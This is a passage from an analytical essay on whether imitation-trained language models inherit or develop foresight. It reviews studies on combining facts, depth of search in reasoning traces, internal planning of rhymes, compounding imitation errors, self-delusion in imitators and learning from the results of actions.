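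Combining facts from different experts was harder. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts from different experts and on two-step questions whose facts a single expert knew. They then tested it on two-step questions that needed facts from two experts. The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Training on more varied phrasings of the single facts raised this to 37%. Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering.

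Combining facts is the most interesting of the three for foresight. If one person writes that a stove's pump has a seal made of a certain rubber, and another writes that this rubber cracks below −30 °C, a model that combines these facts can warn about a failure that neither writer foresaw. The results suggest that a model is much more likely to make such a connection if it writes out the steps.

### Finding what nobody knew

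Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their framework, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Yudkowsky's argument does allow for discovery, because outcomes in text can contain patterns nobody has noticed. Suppose 3,000 trip reports mention the pump's make, the temperature and the day the pump failed, and no one has compared them. A model trained to predict such reports might learn that one make tends to fail in the second week, which no writer knew. Janus argues more generally in *Simulators* that what a model can learn from data is limited by the structure of the world that the data reveal together, not by the ability of the best demonstrator.

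Byrnes has proposed a much harder test. Millions of language models would run in a sealed box with a virtual-reality environment for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data. They would pass if they built new sciences and technologies on the scale of what people have built since 30,000 BC. People did this with much the same brains throughout and no training data from outside. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not pass the test. In an earlier essay, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he calls this ability "autonomous learning" and connects it with people's ability to tell whether ideas are coherent.

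The models would need somewhere to keep what they discovered. They could store the new sciences as text to read, while their weights stay fixed. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes accepts that a model could in a trivial sense do anything this way, because it could follow written instructions for emulating any computer program. But it could do that without understanding what the program was doing, and he thinks real understanding has to be in the weights.

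The other possibility is to keep updating the weights, which requires a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If the models keep whatever they rate as correct, Byrnes expects errors to build up, because the models would train on their own mistakes, become more confident in them, and base further work on them. He thinks the selection has to depend on whether the ideas achieve something. Over centuries, what the models learned from people would then matter less and less.

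A critic replied that only systematic errors would build up, since random ones would cancel out. He also thought that a later model might be smart enough to recognise an earlier one's biases, so the models could keep correcting themselves. The three-player example supports both Byrnes and the critic. Voting would remove random errors in the box too, but a million copies of one model, unlike a million independent experts, are likely to share most of their blind spots. If 60% of the copies make the same mistake and the next model trains on the majority's answer, it will make that mistake every time. Correcting the mistake would require a check other than the vote, which could be an experiment in the virtual environment or, if the critic is right, a model with better judgement than its predecessor.

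Another critic argued that the thought experiment shows a shortcoming of current models rather than a limit of imitation. People in the box would invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too, and a model that failed would be a poor imitator. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a student, Joe, as he is today, and can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he claims it can't imitate the change from one to the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data. If it were trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, it would learn category theory and the usual beginners' misunderstandings, but not how to make sense of a subject that doesn't exist yet.

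This claim is narrower than the claim that imitation can never lead to discovery, and it depends on how training generalizes, which argument can't settle. A third critic suggested training a system purely by imitation, but with improved algorithms that copy people over much longer periods, including how they learn. Byrnes asked what would update the weights once the human teacher was gone. If a built-in learning algorithm would, then what the system learns from that point would come at least partly from that algorithm.

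Some people at the AI companies expect models to be able to keep learning after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sees some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas, who predicts a satisfying solution in 2026. A solution would remove one of Byrnes's reasons for thinking the box would fail. But if the models keep the ideas that worked when they tried them, the box's success wouldn't be a success for imitation. For example, a model that packed for a simulated plateau, ran out of water and changed its list would have learned from the results of its own choice.

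## Whether models look ahead when they choose

The views disagree first about whether the model looks ahead at all while it answers, or whether the writers did all the looking ahead before their text was collected. Settling this requires evidence about how models choose.

### Looking ahead in the text and in the world

A model writing a packing list could look ahead in the text, by anticipating the words that are coming, or in the world, by anticipating what an action would cause. In the first case, it might have "spare stove parts" ready while it is still writing "and whatever you do, don't forget the". In the second, it might work out that the party will have no water if the pump fails, and include them for that reason.

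A model can look ahead in the text without looking ahead in the world, and vice versa. It could settle on "buy fuel on arrival" ten words in advance without considering whether anyone sells fuel there. It could also work through a pump failure one sentence at a time without knowing how its next sentence will end. Foresight about the expedition requires looking ahead in the world, because looking ahead in the text only anticipates the text itself, as when a poet picks the start of a line for the rhyme it will lead to.

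### Search trees in written reasoning

Board games are convenient for studying whether models look ahead to the consequences of their actions, because the rules fix what each move leads to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go in any empty cell. They avoided chess and Go because training data contains so many games of each that a model might play from memory. Each pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404.

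Many of these models write out a long reasoning trace before they move. Complete traces were available for 14 models, 9,696 traces in all. GPT-5 turned the moves considered in each trace into a tree, with the model's possible first moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. As a check, a person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5 found the same maximum depth as the person in 98.6% of them and didn't systematically miss the deeper moves.

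The models' trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies and a range of 1.00 to 3.48. A ply is one move by one player, so a typical model's tree covered its own move and, on many turns, a reply. Van Opheusden and colleagues had earlier estimated that people playing the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and that experts look further than beginners.

Models that searched more tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger trees and won more often when the researchers set it to a higher reasoning effort. But across models, the benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked deeper didn't win significantly more. Depth and breadth tended to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 14 models.

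### Predicting the move from the tree

A model could write out an opponent's reply and then ignore it when choosing a move. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting a model's move. All four use a heuristic, h(s), that scores a board position s. It adds points for pieces near the centre and for lines that could still become four in a row, and subtracts the same for the opponent. They fitted the weights of these features to each language model's moves.

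The full-tree rule gives a position the value

V(s) = h(s), if the trace goes no further

V(s) = max V(s′), if the model moves next

V(s) = min V(s′), if the opponent moves next

where s′ runs over the positions that the trace considers after s. Passing values from the ends of the tree back towards the first move is called value backup. The myopic rule skips it, scoring the position right after each first move and ignoring everything deeper.

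Suppose a trace considers two first moves. Move A makes three in a row, while move B is quieter. The trace also considers two replies to each, and the scores, which are invented, come out like this:

| First move | Score right after it | Scores after the two replies | Full-tree value | Myopic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 and 3 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 1 |

The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for the model, so the full-tree rule favours B, while the myopic rule favours A. Each rule makes the probability of a move proportional to exp(V), which gives A a probability of about 73% under the myopic rule and 27% under the full-tree rule. Choosing A is therefore some evidence that the model follows the myopic rule.

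The discount rule is a compromise in which a setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the deeper positions count:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (the max or min of V(s′))

In the example, A is worth 2 − 3γ and B is worth 1 − γ, so A is worth more when γ is below 0.5. The no-tree rule applies the heuristic to every legal move without using the trace.

The rules that used the trees predicted moves better than the no-tree rule, so the traces contain information about the choice. But the myopic rule beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable data. When the two disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. For people, by contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule.

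Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general heuristic, in case their first one was bad at judging distant positions. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule. But γ rose to 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B and to 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so these models may give deeper positions some weight.

The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage because the trees are incomplete. Suppose a model writes out replies only to the move it rates highest. The rule lowers that move's score to the value of its worst reply and leaves the other moves' scores unchanged, so it tends to predict one of the others. But the model may reasonably have treated the other moves as having bad replies too. Changing the traces and checking whether the moves change gives better evidence.

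### Removing parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues did this with three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace by which first move it discussed and how far ahead it looked. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model that had written it, and had the model choose again without further reasoning. They always deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision, so that the model couldn't just repeat it.

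| Also deleted | How often the move changed, in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the largest branch it did not choose | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the move it chose | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs that look only one ply ahead | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, except paragraphs on the first move or on replies to it | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

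Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the written reasoning does matter. But putting back only the paragraphs about the move itself was nearly enough to restore the original choice. Adding the opponent's replies made a difference of at most 2.1 percentage points.

This fits the myopic rule, but the paragraphs that look one ply ahead can include verdicts. A paragraph saying that a move "looks strong" mentions only that move, even if the model considered replies to reach that verdict. The deeper text might therefore have influenced the choice through such verdicts.

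The models still picked the same move on about 40% to 68% of turns after everything about it was deleted from the text. The remaining text, such as an opening survey of threats on the board, may have been enough to lead them to it. They may also have recognized a good move from the position alone.

These results support a learned rule, applied to the positions one move ahead, more than the other two ways to produce a far-sighted choice. Such a rule can contain foresight, because a player who has learned that an opponent's open three in a row is dangerous can block it without working out what would happen on the next turn. Models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more often. Stored answers are a less likely explanation, because the game is uncommon and the choice depended on which moves the model had just discussed.

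The results also complicate the simulator view, because a model can write the look-ahead a careful player would write and then make much the same choice it would have made without it. In the plateau example, this would be like writing a paragraph about the airline's ban on stove fuel and then packing the stove anyway.

Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. The network may be bad at gathering values scattered over a long trace, or it may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring its deeper predictions may also improve its choices, if those predictions are often wrong.

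### What the game leaves open

The comparison with people is rough because Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred human depth by fitting a model to people's moves, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the language models' depth from what the models wrote. A language model may consider moves without writing them down, as people do. Chen and colleagues studied only one game, and they couldn't include the traces of 13 models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the developers release only summaries.

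All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the tree analysis on models from late 2026, and closed models don't provide the full traces it requires. The closest evidence on newer models is their results in games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 50 betting games. A program generated the games, so the models could not have memorized solutions.

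The researchers measured how much the comparison between actions in each game depended on later play and unseen cards. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips per game in the third of games where the comparison depended least on them, 3.0 in the middle third, and 5.0 in the third where it depended most. In games that required planning, models also tended to earn more when their traces contained more reasoning about later stages.

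This suggests written look-ahead may be more useful to some recent models than it was in four-in-a-row. But the association doesn't show that the reasoning caused the better play. Stronger models could also play well because they have better rules for judging a hand. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model far behind the rest, also accounts for much of the gap. So the results neither confirm nor overturn Chen and colleagues' finding.

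Reinforcement learning can widen a model's search without deepening it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used a similar method to turn traces from move-based puzzles into trees. As reinforcement learning went on, the models considered more alternatives at each point, but the maximum depth stayed roughly the same.

### Evidence from inside a network

Traces can't show what a network computes but doesn't write down. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of learned look-ahead inside a chess network. This makes it more plausible that the ChessBench network does some internal search, but it doesn't establish that language models do.

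Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for strategic concepts inside three small language models they had trained on tic-tac-toe. They used reinforcement learning, but the reward for a best move came from a program that had searched the game to the end, so the models, like the ChessBench networks, learned from a search program's evaluations of moves.

The models improved a great deal, but what they learned depended heavily on how the prompt presented the board. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words. When one board was a rotation or reflection of another, the models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. Their internal activity varied mainly with whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, and much less with the strategic situation, such as whether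 a player had to block.

All this looks like a collection of learned rules tied to the prompt. But Nagar and Tan measured which concepts were most prominent, and a network might still use a less prominent one. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence that a language model looks ahead internally comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku writing poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought and picked a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

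The researchers broke the network's activity into features, which are patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these and activated a feature for "green", the model became likely to end the line with "green" instead. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

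This supports run-time look-ahead, because the model represented an ending and then wrote a line that led to it. Recalling a stored couplet wouldn't explain why the line adapted to an ending the researchers had chosen. But the model was looking ahead to words in its text, which required knowledge of which words rhyme and how a sentence can end on one, not a prediction of what a hungry rabbit would do.

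Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give two conditions a network must meet to count as planning without writing a plan. It must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that make room for the later one, which they call backward planning. A network that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is", so the example doesn't meet the second condition.

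Researchers found a simple case of both forward and backward planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version represented "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a". When they switched off the features for "accountant", "an" became less likely. In rhyming couplets, though, the Qwen models showed forward planning without clear backward planning. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme in the larger models, but the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better.

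Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in other large open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the ending to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line. So a network can contain information about a future word at the line break without using it there.

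Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activity at the line break moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Because these models are much smaller than Claude, Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies rather than a refutation.

By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) claims to find evidence of internal planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of a plan. That study looks for a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", which a network can carry forward without having picked a specific word.

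Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning should be rare in pretrained models because the training text continues as its writer wrote it, whatever the model predicts. A model that fails to anticipate "accountant" therefore never has to finish a sentence that it started badly. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model does have to continue from its earlier words, so they suggest that this training may create more pressure to plan.

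### False first steps

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer a different explanation for short-sighted models. They start from the point that predicting the next word well can involve considering whole responses:

p(next word | prompt) = Σ p(next word | response) × p(response | prompt)

where the sum runs over the possible responses. Training on human text should therefore encourage a model to anticipate how its answer will go. But models write slightly differently from people, so a prompt written by a person is somewhat unfamiliar to them. The model is unsure which response fits, falls back on what is common for that type of task, and may begin badly. As its own words accumulate, the context becomes more familiar and the model settles on a response that suits the prompt better.

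The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The researchers measured how well the network's activity accounted for the number it would write eight tokens later. The activity accounted for the numbers poorly early in a sequence, but later it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's.

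They interpret this as the models committing to a plan and sticking to it. But predicting a later number from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network planned it, as Hanna and Ameisen point out with the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. The models' guesses may have become easier to predict because they became more repetitive. With thousands of internal values and only 69 sequences, the analysis could also have found a good fit partly by chance.

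The other experiment tests the gap between outside text and the model's own more directly. The researchers gave each model 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked it to continue. They then gave it only the 64 numbers it had written and asked it to continue again. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own numbers, as the theory predicts.

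The full results are more mixed. The researchers tried seven different averages. For Llama, the change of context made a significant difference at five of them, moving its first number closer to the true average at three and further away at two. For Qwen, the direct comparison showed no significant difference at any of the seven, although its first numbers were significantly off in fewer cases after its own text.

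Yan and colleagues provide modest evidence that unfamiliar context can make the start of a response worse. If they are right, a model might begin a packing list with the usual items and adapt to the particular trip only after writing for a while. That would suggest that the model follows a learned rule at the start and does some look-ahead at run time later. This would apply only to looking ahead in text, since nothing in either experiment depended on what an action would cause. Yan and colleagues also caution that ordinary prose may not show the same pattern as lists of numbers.

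## What happens in situations the writers did not foresee

The views also differ on how far inherited foresight reaches. If the foresight belongs to the writers, a model's choices should get worse in situations that none of them faced. If a model has learned to work through consequences, or has combined facts that no single writer knew, it might still choose well there. A model can end up in such a situation because of outside events, as with the party that couldn't get stove fuel, or because it made a mistake that its demonstrators didn't make.

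### How mistakes compound

Suppose a model trained on the diaries of careful guides leads a party across the plateau, one decision at a time. On day three it doesn't have anyone check the fuel bottles, and half the fuel leaks away. Careful guides rarely lose fuel, so their diaries contain little about what to do next. The model is now more likely to make another mistake, which may lead to a situation that the diaries cover even less.

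Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take as their starting point. Let e be the imitator's error rate per step in situations that the demonstrator reached, and let T be the number of steps. If a bad step costs at most 1, the imitator's expected extra cost is at most

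e × T²

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per step and T = 100 steps, the limit is 100 errors, so every step could go wrong. If errors didn't compound, the expected number of errors would be 0.01 × 100 = 1.

The square comes from the worst case, in which the mistake happens at the first step. An imitator that always gets the first of 100 steps wrong but would get the other 99 right has an average error rate of 1%. But if that first mistake is irreversible, the imitator never reaches the situations it would have handled well, and it fails on all 100 steps.

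Other arrangements do less harm. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / 4e + 1/2

or about 29 for the same e and T. The formula fits a series of yes-or-no answers in which a mistake carries over to later answers until another mistake reverses it.

The loss is much lower when mistakes are easy to recover from. Let u be the most loss that one wrong step can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is then at most u × e × T, provided that e is the error rate in the situations the *imitator* reaches. With u = 1, this brings the limit back down to 1.

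The imitator has to train on those situations to get a low error rate in them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, lets the imitator act and asks the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it reached. It then adds her answers to the training data, retrains the imitator and repeats. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Developers can't do this with most web text, because the guides aren't available to say what they would do about the leaking bottle. But the web also has diaries by careless people who lost their fuel and described how they coped, so a model trained on these as well as the best guides' diaries has probably seen more recoveries than one trained only on the best guides' diaries.

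### When longer tasks need not cost more

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, remove much of the penalty for long tasks. They study imitators trained by minimizing −log p, as in pretraining. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the most that a whole task can pay, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. For example, a learner that chooses among a million policies after 10,000 demonstrations will, with 95% confidence, lose at most 1.4% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the limit grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the task pays a fixed amount at the end, the limit doesn't grow at all.

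The proof concerns the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at least once during the task. Until the first departure they are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them performs the task. Foster and colleagues can therefore put an upper limit on it using only the demonstrator's records. Their result is consistent with that of Ross and Bagnell, who asked how much harm a given error rate could do, while Foster and colleagues ask how much harm remains possible after a given number of demonstrations.

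Their result has several conditions:

- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does.
- The demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can represent. Otherwise the length of the task can multiply whatever error remains.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If her choices vary and every step counts, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, though not if any single action makes little difference to the outcome.

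Language models meet the first condition, but web text fits the others less well. Its writers disagree, and their choices depend on facts the text leaves out. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach and wording, so a writer's habits may be complex even when the rule for what counts as correct is simple. The researchers prove that choosing the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable can fail in such cases, and they give a method that learns the rule for correctness instead.

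Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which one neural network imitated another. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, making the task longer didn't noticeably widen the gap between imitator and demonstrator. The gap did widen in a task closer to language, closing a series of open brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. An expedition can likewise get longer by repeating a task, such as melting snow every day, or by adding stages to the route, which makes it harder to plan.

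Most importantly for inherited foresight, the guarantee covers only the kind of task in the demonstrations. On those tasks, it limits how often an imitator departs from what the demonstrators did.

### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of language models, makes a simpler argument about length. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

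(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concludes that models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers unless researchers redesign them.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every token, whatever came before. In a packing list, most of the risk is in a few tokens, such as the amount of fuel, and a longer list doesn't necessarily contain more of them. Mistakes also tend to occur together, since a model that misreads the length of the trip will get both the food and the fuel wrong. If the average number of mistakes per answer stays the same, this clustering means that more answers have no mistakes.

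The calculation also assumes that a mistake is always fatal. But a model can write that it has made a mistake and correct it. Suppose it leaves the right track with probability 0.01 at each step and, when off it, returns with probability 0.1. Over a long answer it will be on the right track about

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

of the time, however long the answer is. These numbers are invented, but Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown network, which learned to backtrack from a solver's records, shows that a model can learn to recover by imitation.

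LeCun's calculation therefore doesn't show that long answers must fail, but it does show why recovery matters. A model can only recover from a mistake it notices. A contradiction on the page is fairly easy to notice. If a plan says "buy fuel on arrival" and the destination has no fuel, the mistake is harder to notice, because nothing contradicts the plan until the party lands.

### Choices that rested on hidden knowledge

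An imitator can also go wrong without departing from the demonstrator's habits at all. Suppose a doctor tests her patients for an infection, which 20% of them have. She prescribes a drug to 90% of those who test positive and, for other reasons, to 10% of those who test negative. (Assume that the test is always right.) Her notes record her prescriptions and how the patients got on, but not the test results. Among the patients who got the drug, the share who had tested positive is

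(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

A model trained on the notes learns that patients who are prescribed the drug probably have the infection, which is true of the doctor's patients. The model then writes notes for new patients without seeing any test results. It prescribes the drug as often as she did, 26% of the time, but to patients picked at random, so only 20% of those who get it have the infection. When it continues a note, however, it treats the prescription it wrote as evidence of a positive test and predicts what happens next as if the chance of infection were 69%.

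Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion. If θ is the hidden fact and a is the action, someone watching the doctor should reason that

p(θ | a) ∝ p(a | θ) × p(θ)

because her action depends on θ. A model that chose the action without knowing θ has learned nothing about it, so it should keep to

p(θ | do(a)) = p(θ)

where "do" marks an action that the model itself chose. A model that simply continues text uses the formula for watching someone else.

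Ortega and colleagues simulated the problem with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which is best. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, playing a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out multiplies those odds by 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. Together these double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in a machine that has just paid nothing. The researchers published three 20-round runs of this imitator, and it settled on the wrong machine in two of them. An imitator that didn't count its own choices as evidence found the best machine in all three of its runs.

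The problem is especially serious for copied foresight, because people who plan ahead act on what they have found out. If the doctor were more careful, prescribing to 99% of positive patients and 1% of negative ones, the 69% would rise to 96%, but the model's own prescriptions would be no more likely to go to positive patients. So as the demonstrator's foresight improves, the imitator becomes more confident in choices it made without the demonstrator's information.

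A guide might drill into the ice each morning and lead her party across a frozen lake only when the ice is thick. Her foresight lies in the drilling, but her diary records only "crossed the lake, camped on the far side". Since every crossing in the diary goes well, a model trained on it that writes "cross the lake" will go on to predict a comfortable camp.

More diaries of this sort wouldn't help, because even a perfect predictor of them would make the mistake. Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias remains however much data the learner has and however powerful it is. The problem therefore differs from ordinary imitation error, which more demonstrations reduce. It is also related to how models infer an author from a text. A model that happens to write one careless line can treat that line as evidence that the author is careless, and continue carelessly.

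The problem disappears if the model can see what the demonstrator saw, for example if the prompt includes the test result. It is small if the rest of the text makes the hidden fact fairly clear. A demonstrator who knows the hidden fact can also correct the problem during training, by saying what she would have done after the model chooses an action. As with DAgger, she must be available to answer. Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to do the same with only recorded demonstrations.

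Their evidence consists of theory, a simulation and an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps saying that it serves cheeseburgers. They didn't measure how often real language models make the mistake. Later training on a model's own output might teach it to treat its own words differently from a user's, but it would have learned this from the later training, not from imitating the writers.

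### Copying a way to find out

A diary that did mention the drilling would teach the more useful habit of testing the ice before deciding, which also works on lakes that no guide has visited.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network can learn such a habit from records alone. They built a small world with five variables, A to E, in which changing one variable could change others. The connections differed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and recorded the effects. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best variable to change. The researchers trained a network to imitate the expert's actions, but did not let the network act during training.

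In all the training episodes, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the best variable to E. The network experimented, discovered the connection and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas a network that had learned fixed facts about the variables would have ignored D. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched any of four shortcuts, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E.

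A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The network experimented correctly on combinations of five that had never appeared together in training. Follow-up tests showed that it had to run the experiments itself, because just observing the variables was not enough.

The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. In a text game, one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which feature it was. In the prompt's four worked examples, the secret feature was always one of the same two. When it was the third, the model succeeded only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

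These results show that an imitator can choose well in a situation no demonstrator faced if it copied the demonstrators' method for finding things out. It can then use that method to get the facts from its own experiments.

They also suggest a partial answer to Ortega and colleagues. But the expert in the five-variable world started each episode with no more information than the network had, and the record included all its experiments, so its choices didn't depend on a test hidden from the network. Much web text is more like the guide's diary, which records the decision but leaves out the test. The worlds were also tiny, the network had as many demonstrations as it could use, and the researchers picked the prompt examples that worked best for the two familiar features. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that act during training to learn more robust strategies than systems that learn only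 from records.

### Trying what the demonstrator did not do

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues let models act during training but gave them no rewards. They began with expert demonstrations of tasks such as shopping on a website. At each step, the model proposed alternative actions, and the researchers carried them out and recorded what happened. If the model entered an invalid date, for instance, the record would contain the error message.

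They used these records in two ways. In one, the model learned to predict the result of each action, then trained on the expert's actions as usual. In the other, the model compared the result of the expert's action with the results of its own alternatives, explained in writing why the expert's was better, and then trained on these explanations along with the expert's actions.

The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives success rates in per cent for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B, except on the search task, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

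| Task | No extra training | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Planning trips (TravelPlanner) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Calling software functions (BFCLv3) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Using tools in several domains (Tau-Bench) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
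| Answering questions by searching (SearchQA) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Working on realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat plain imitation in every task and for all three models. Explaining results helped most with trip planning, where the model must satisfy several constraints at once, and predicting them helped most with online shopping. The models also needed fewer demonstrations. In the shopping task, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat plain imitation trained on the full set.

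Tests on unfamiliar versions of the tasks are more relevant to inherited foresight. In the household task, Llama's success rate with imitation alone fell from 80.5% on familiar problems to 63.3% on unfamiliar ones. After learning to predict results, it fell only from 85.9% to 78.1%. In the function-calling task, the unfamiliar problems included some with missing functions or missing information. The score with imitation alone fell from 16.0% to 6.7%, and the new methods reached only 7.6% and 8.0% on the unfamiliar problems. Experience of results therefore made up for most of the loss in the household task but very little of it in the function-calling task.

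Training the model on its own reasons for the expert's actions helped only when it based those reasons on the observed results of alternative actions. When it wrote the reasons without seeing those results, training on them lowered its success rate from 47.3% to 25.0% in shopping and from 80.5% to 74.2% in household chores. This is evidence that the demonstrations lacked information about consequences that the model couldn't reliably supply from its pretraining.

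The training still relied heavily on the demonstrations, because it always treated the expert's action as the right one. The alternatives also started from situations the expert had reached and went only one step further. A model trained this way learns what a wrong click leads to, but not how to recover after ten. When Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning in three of the tasks, the models that had learned from results still did better than those that had only imitated.

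Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) say in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that imitators can handle unseen situations that share structure with the demonstrations. The household and function-calling results fit this. New rooms and objects follow the same rules as the old ones, but when a function is missing, the usual sequence of actions no longer works.

### Mistakes that give no warning

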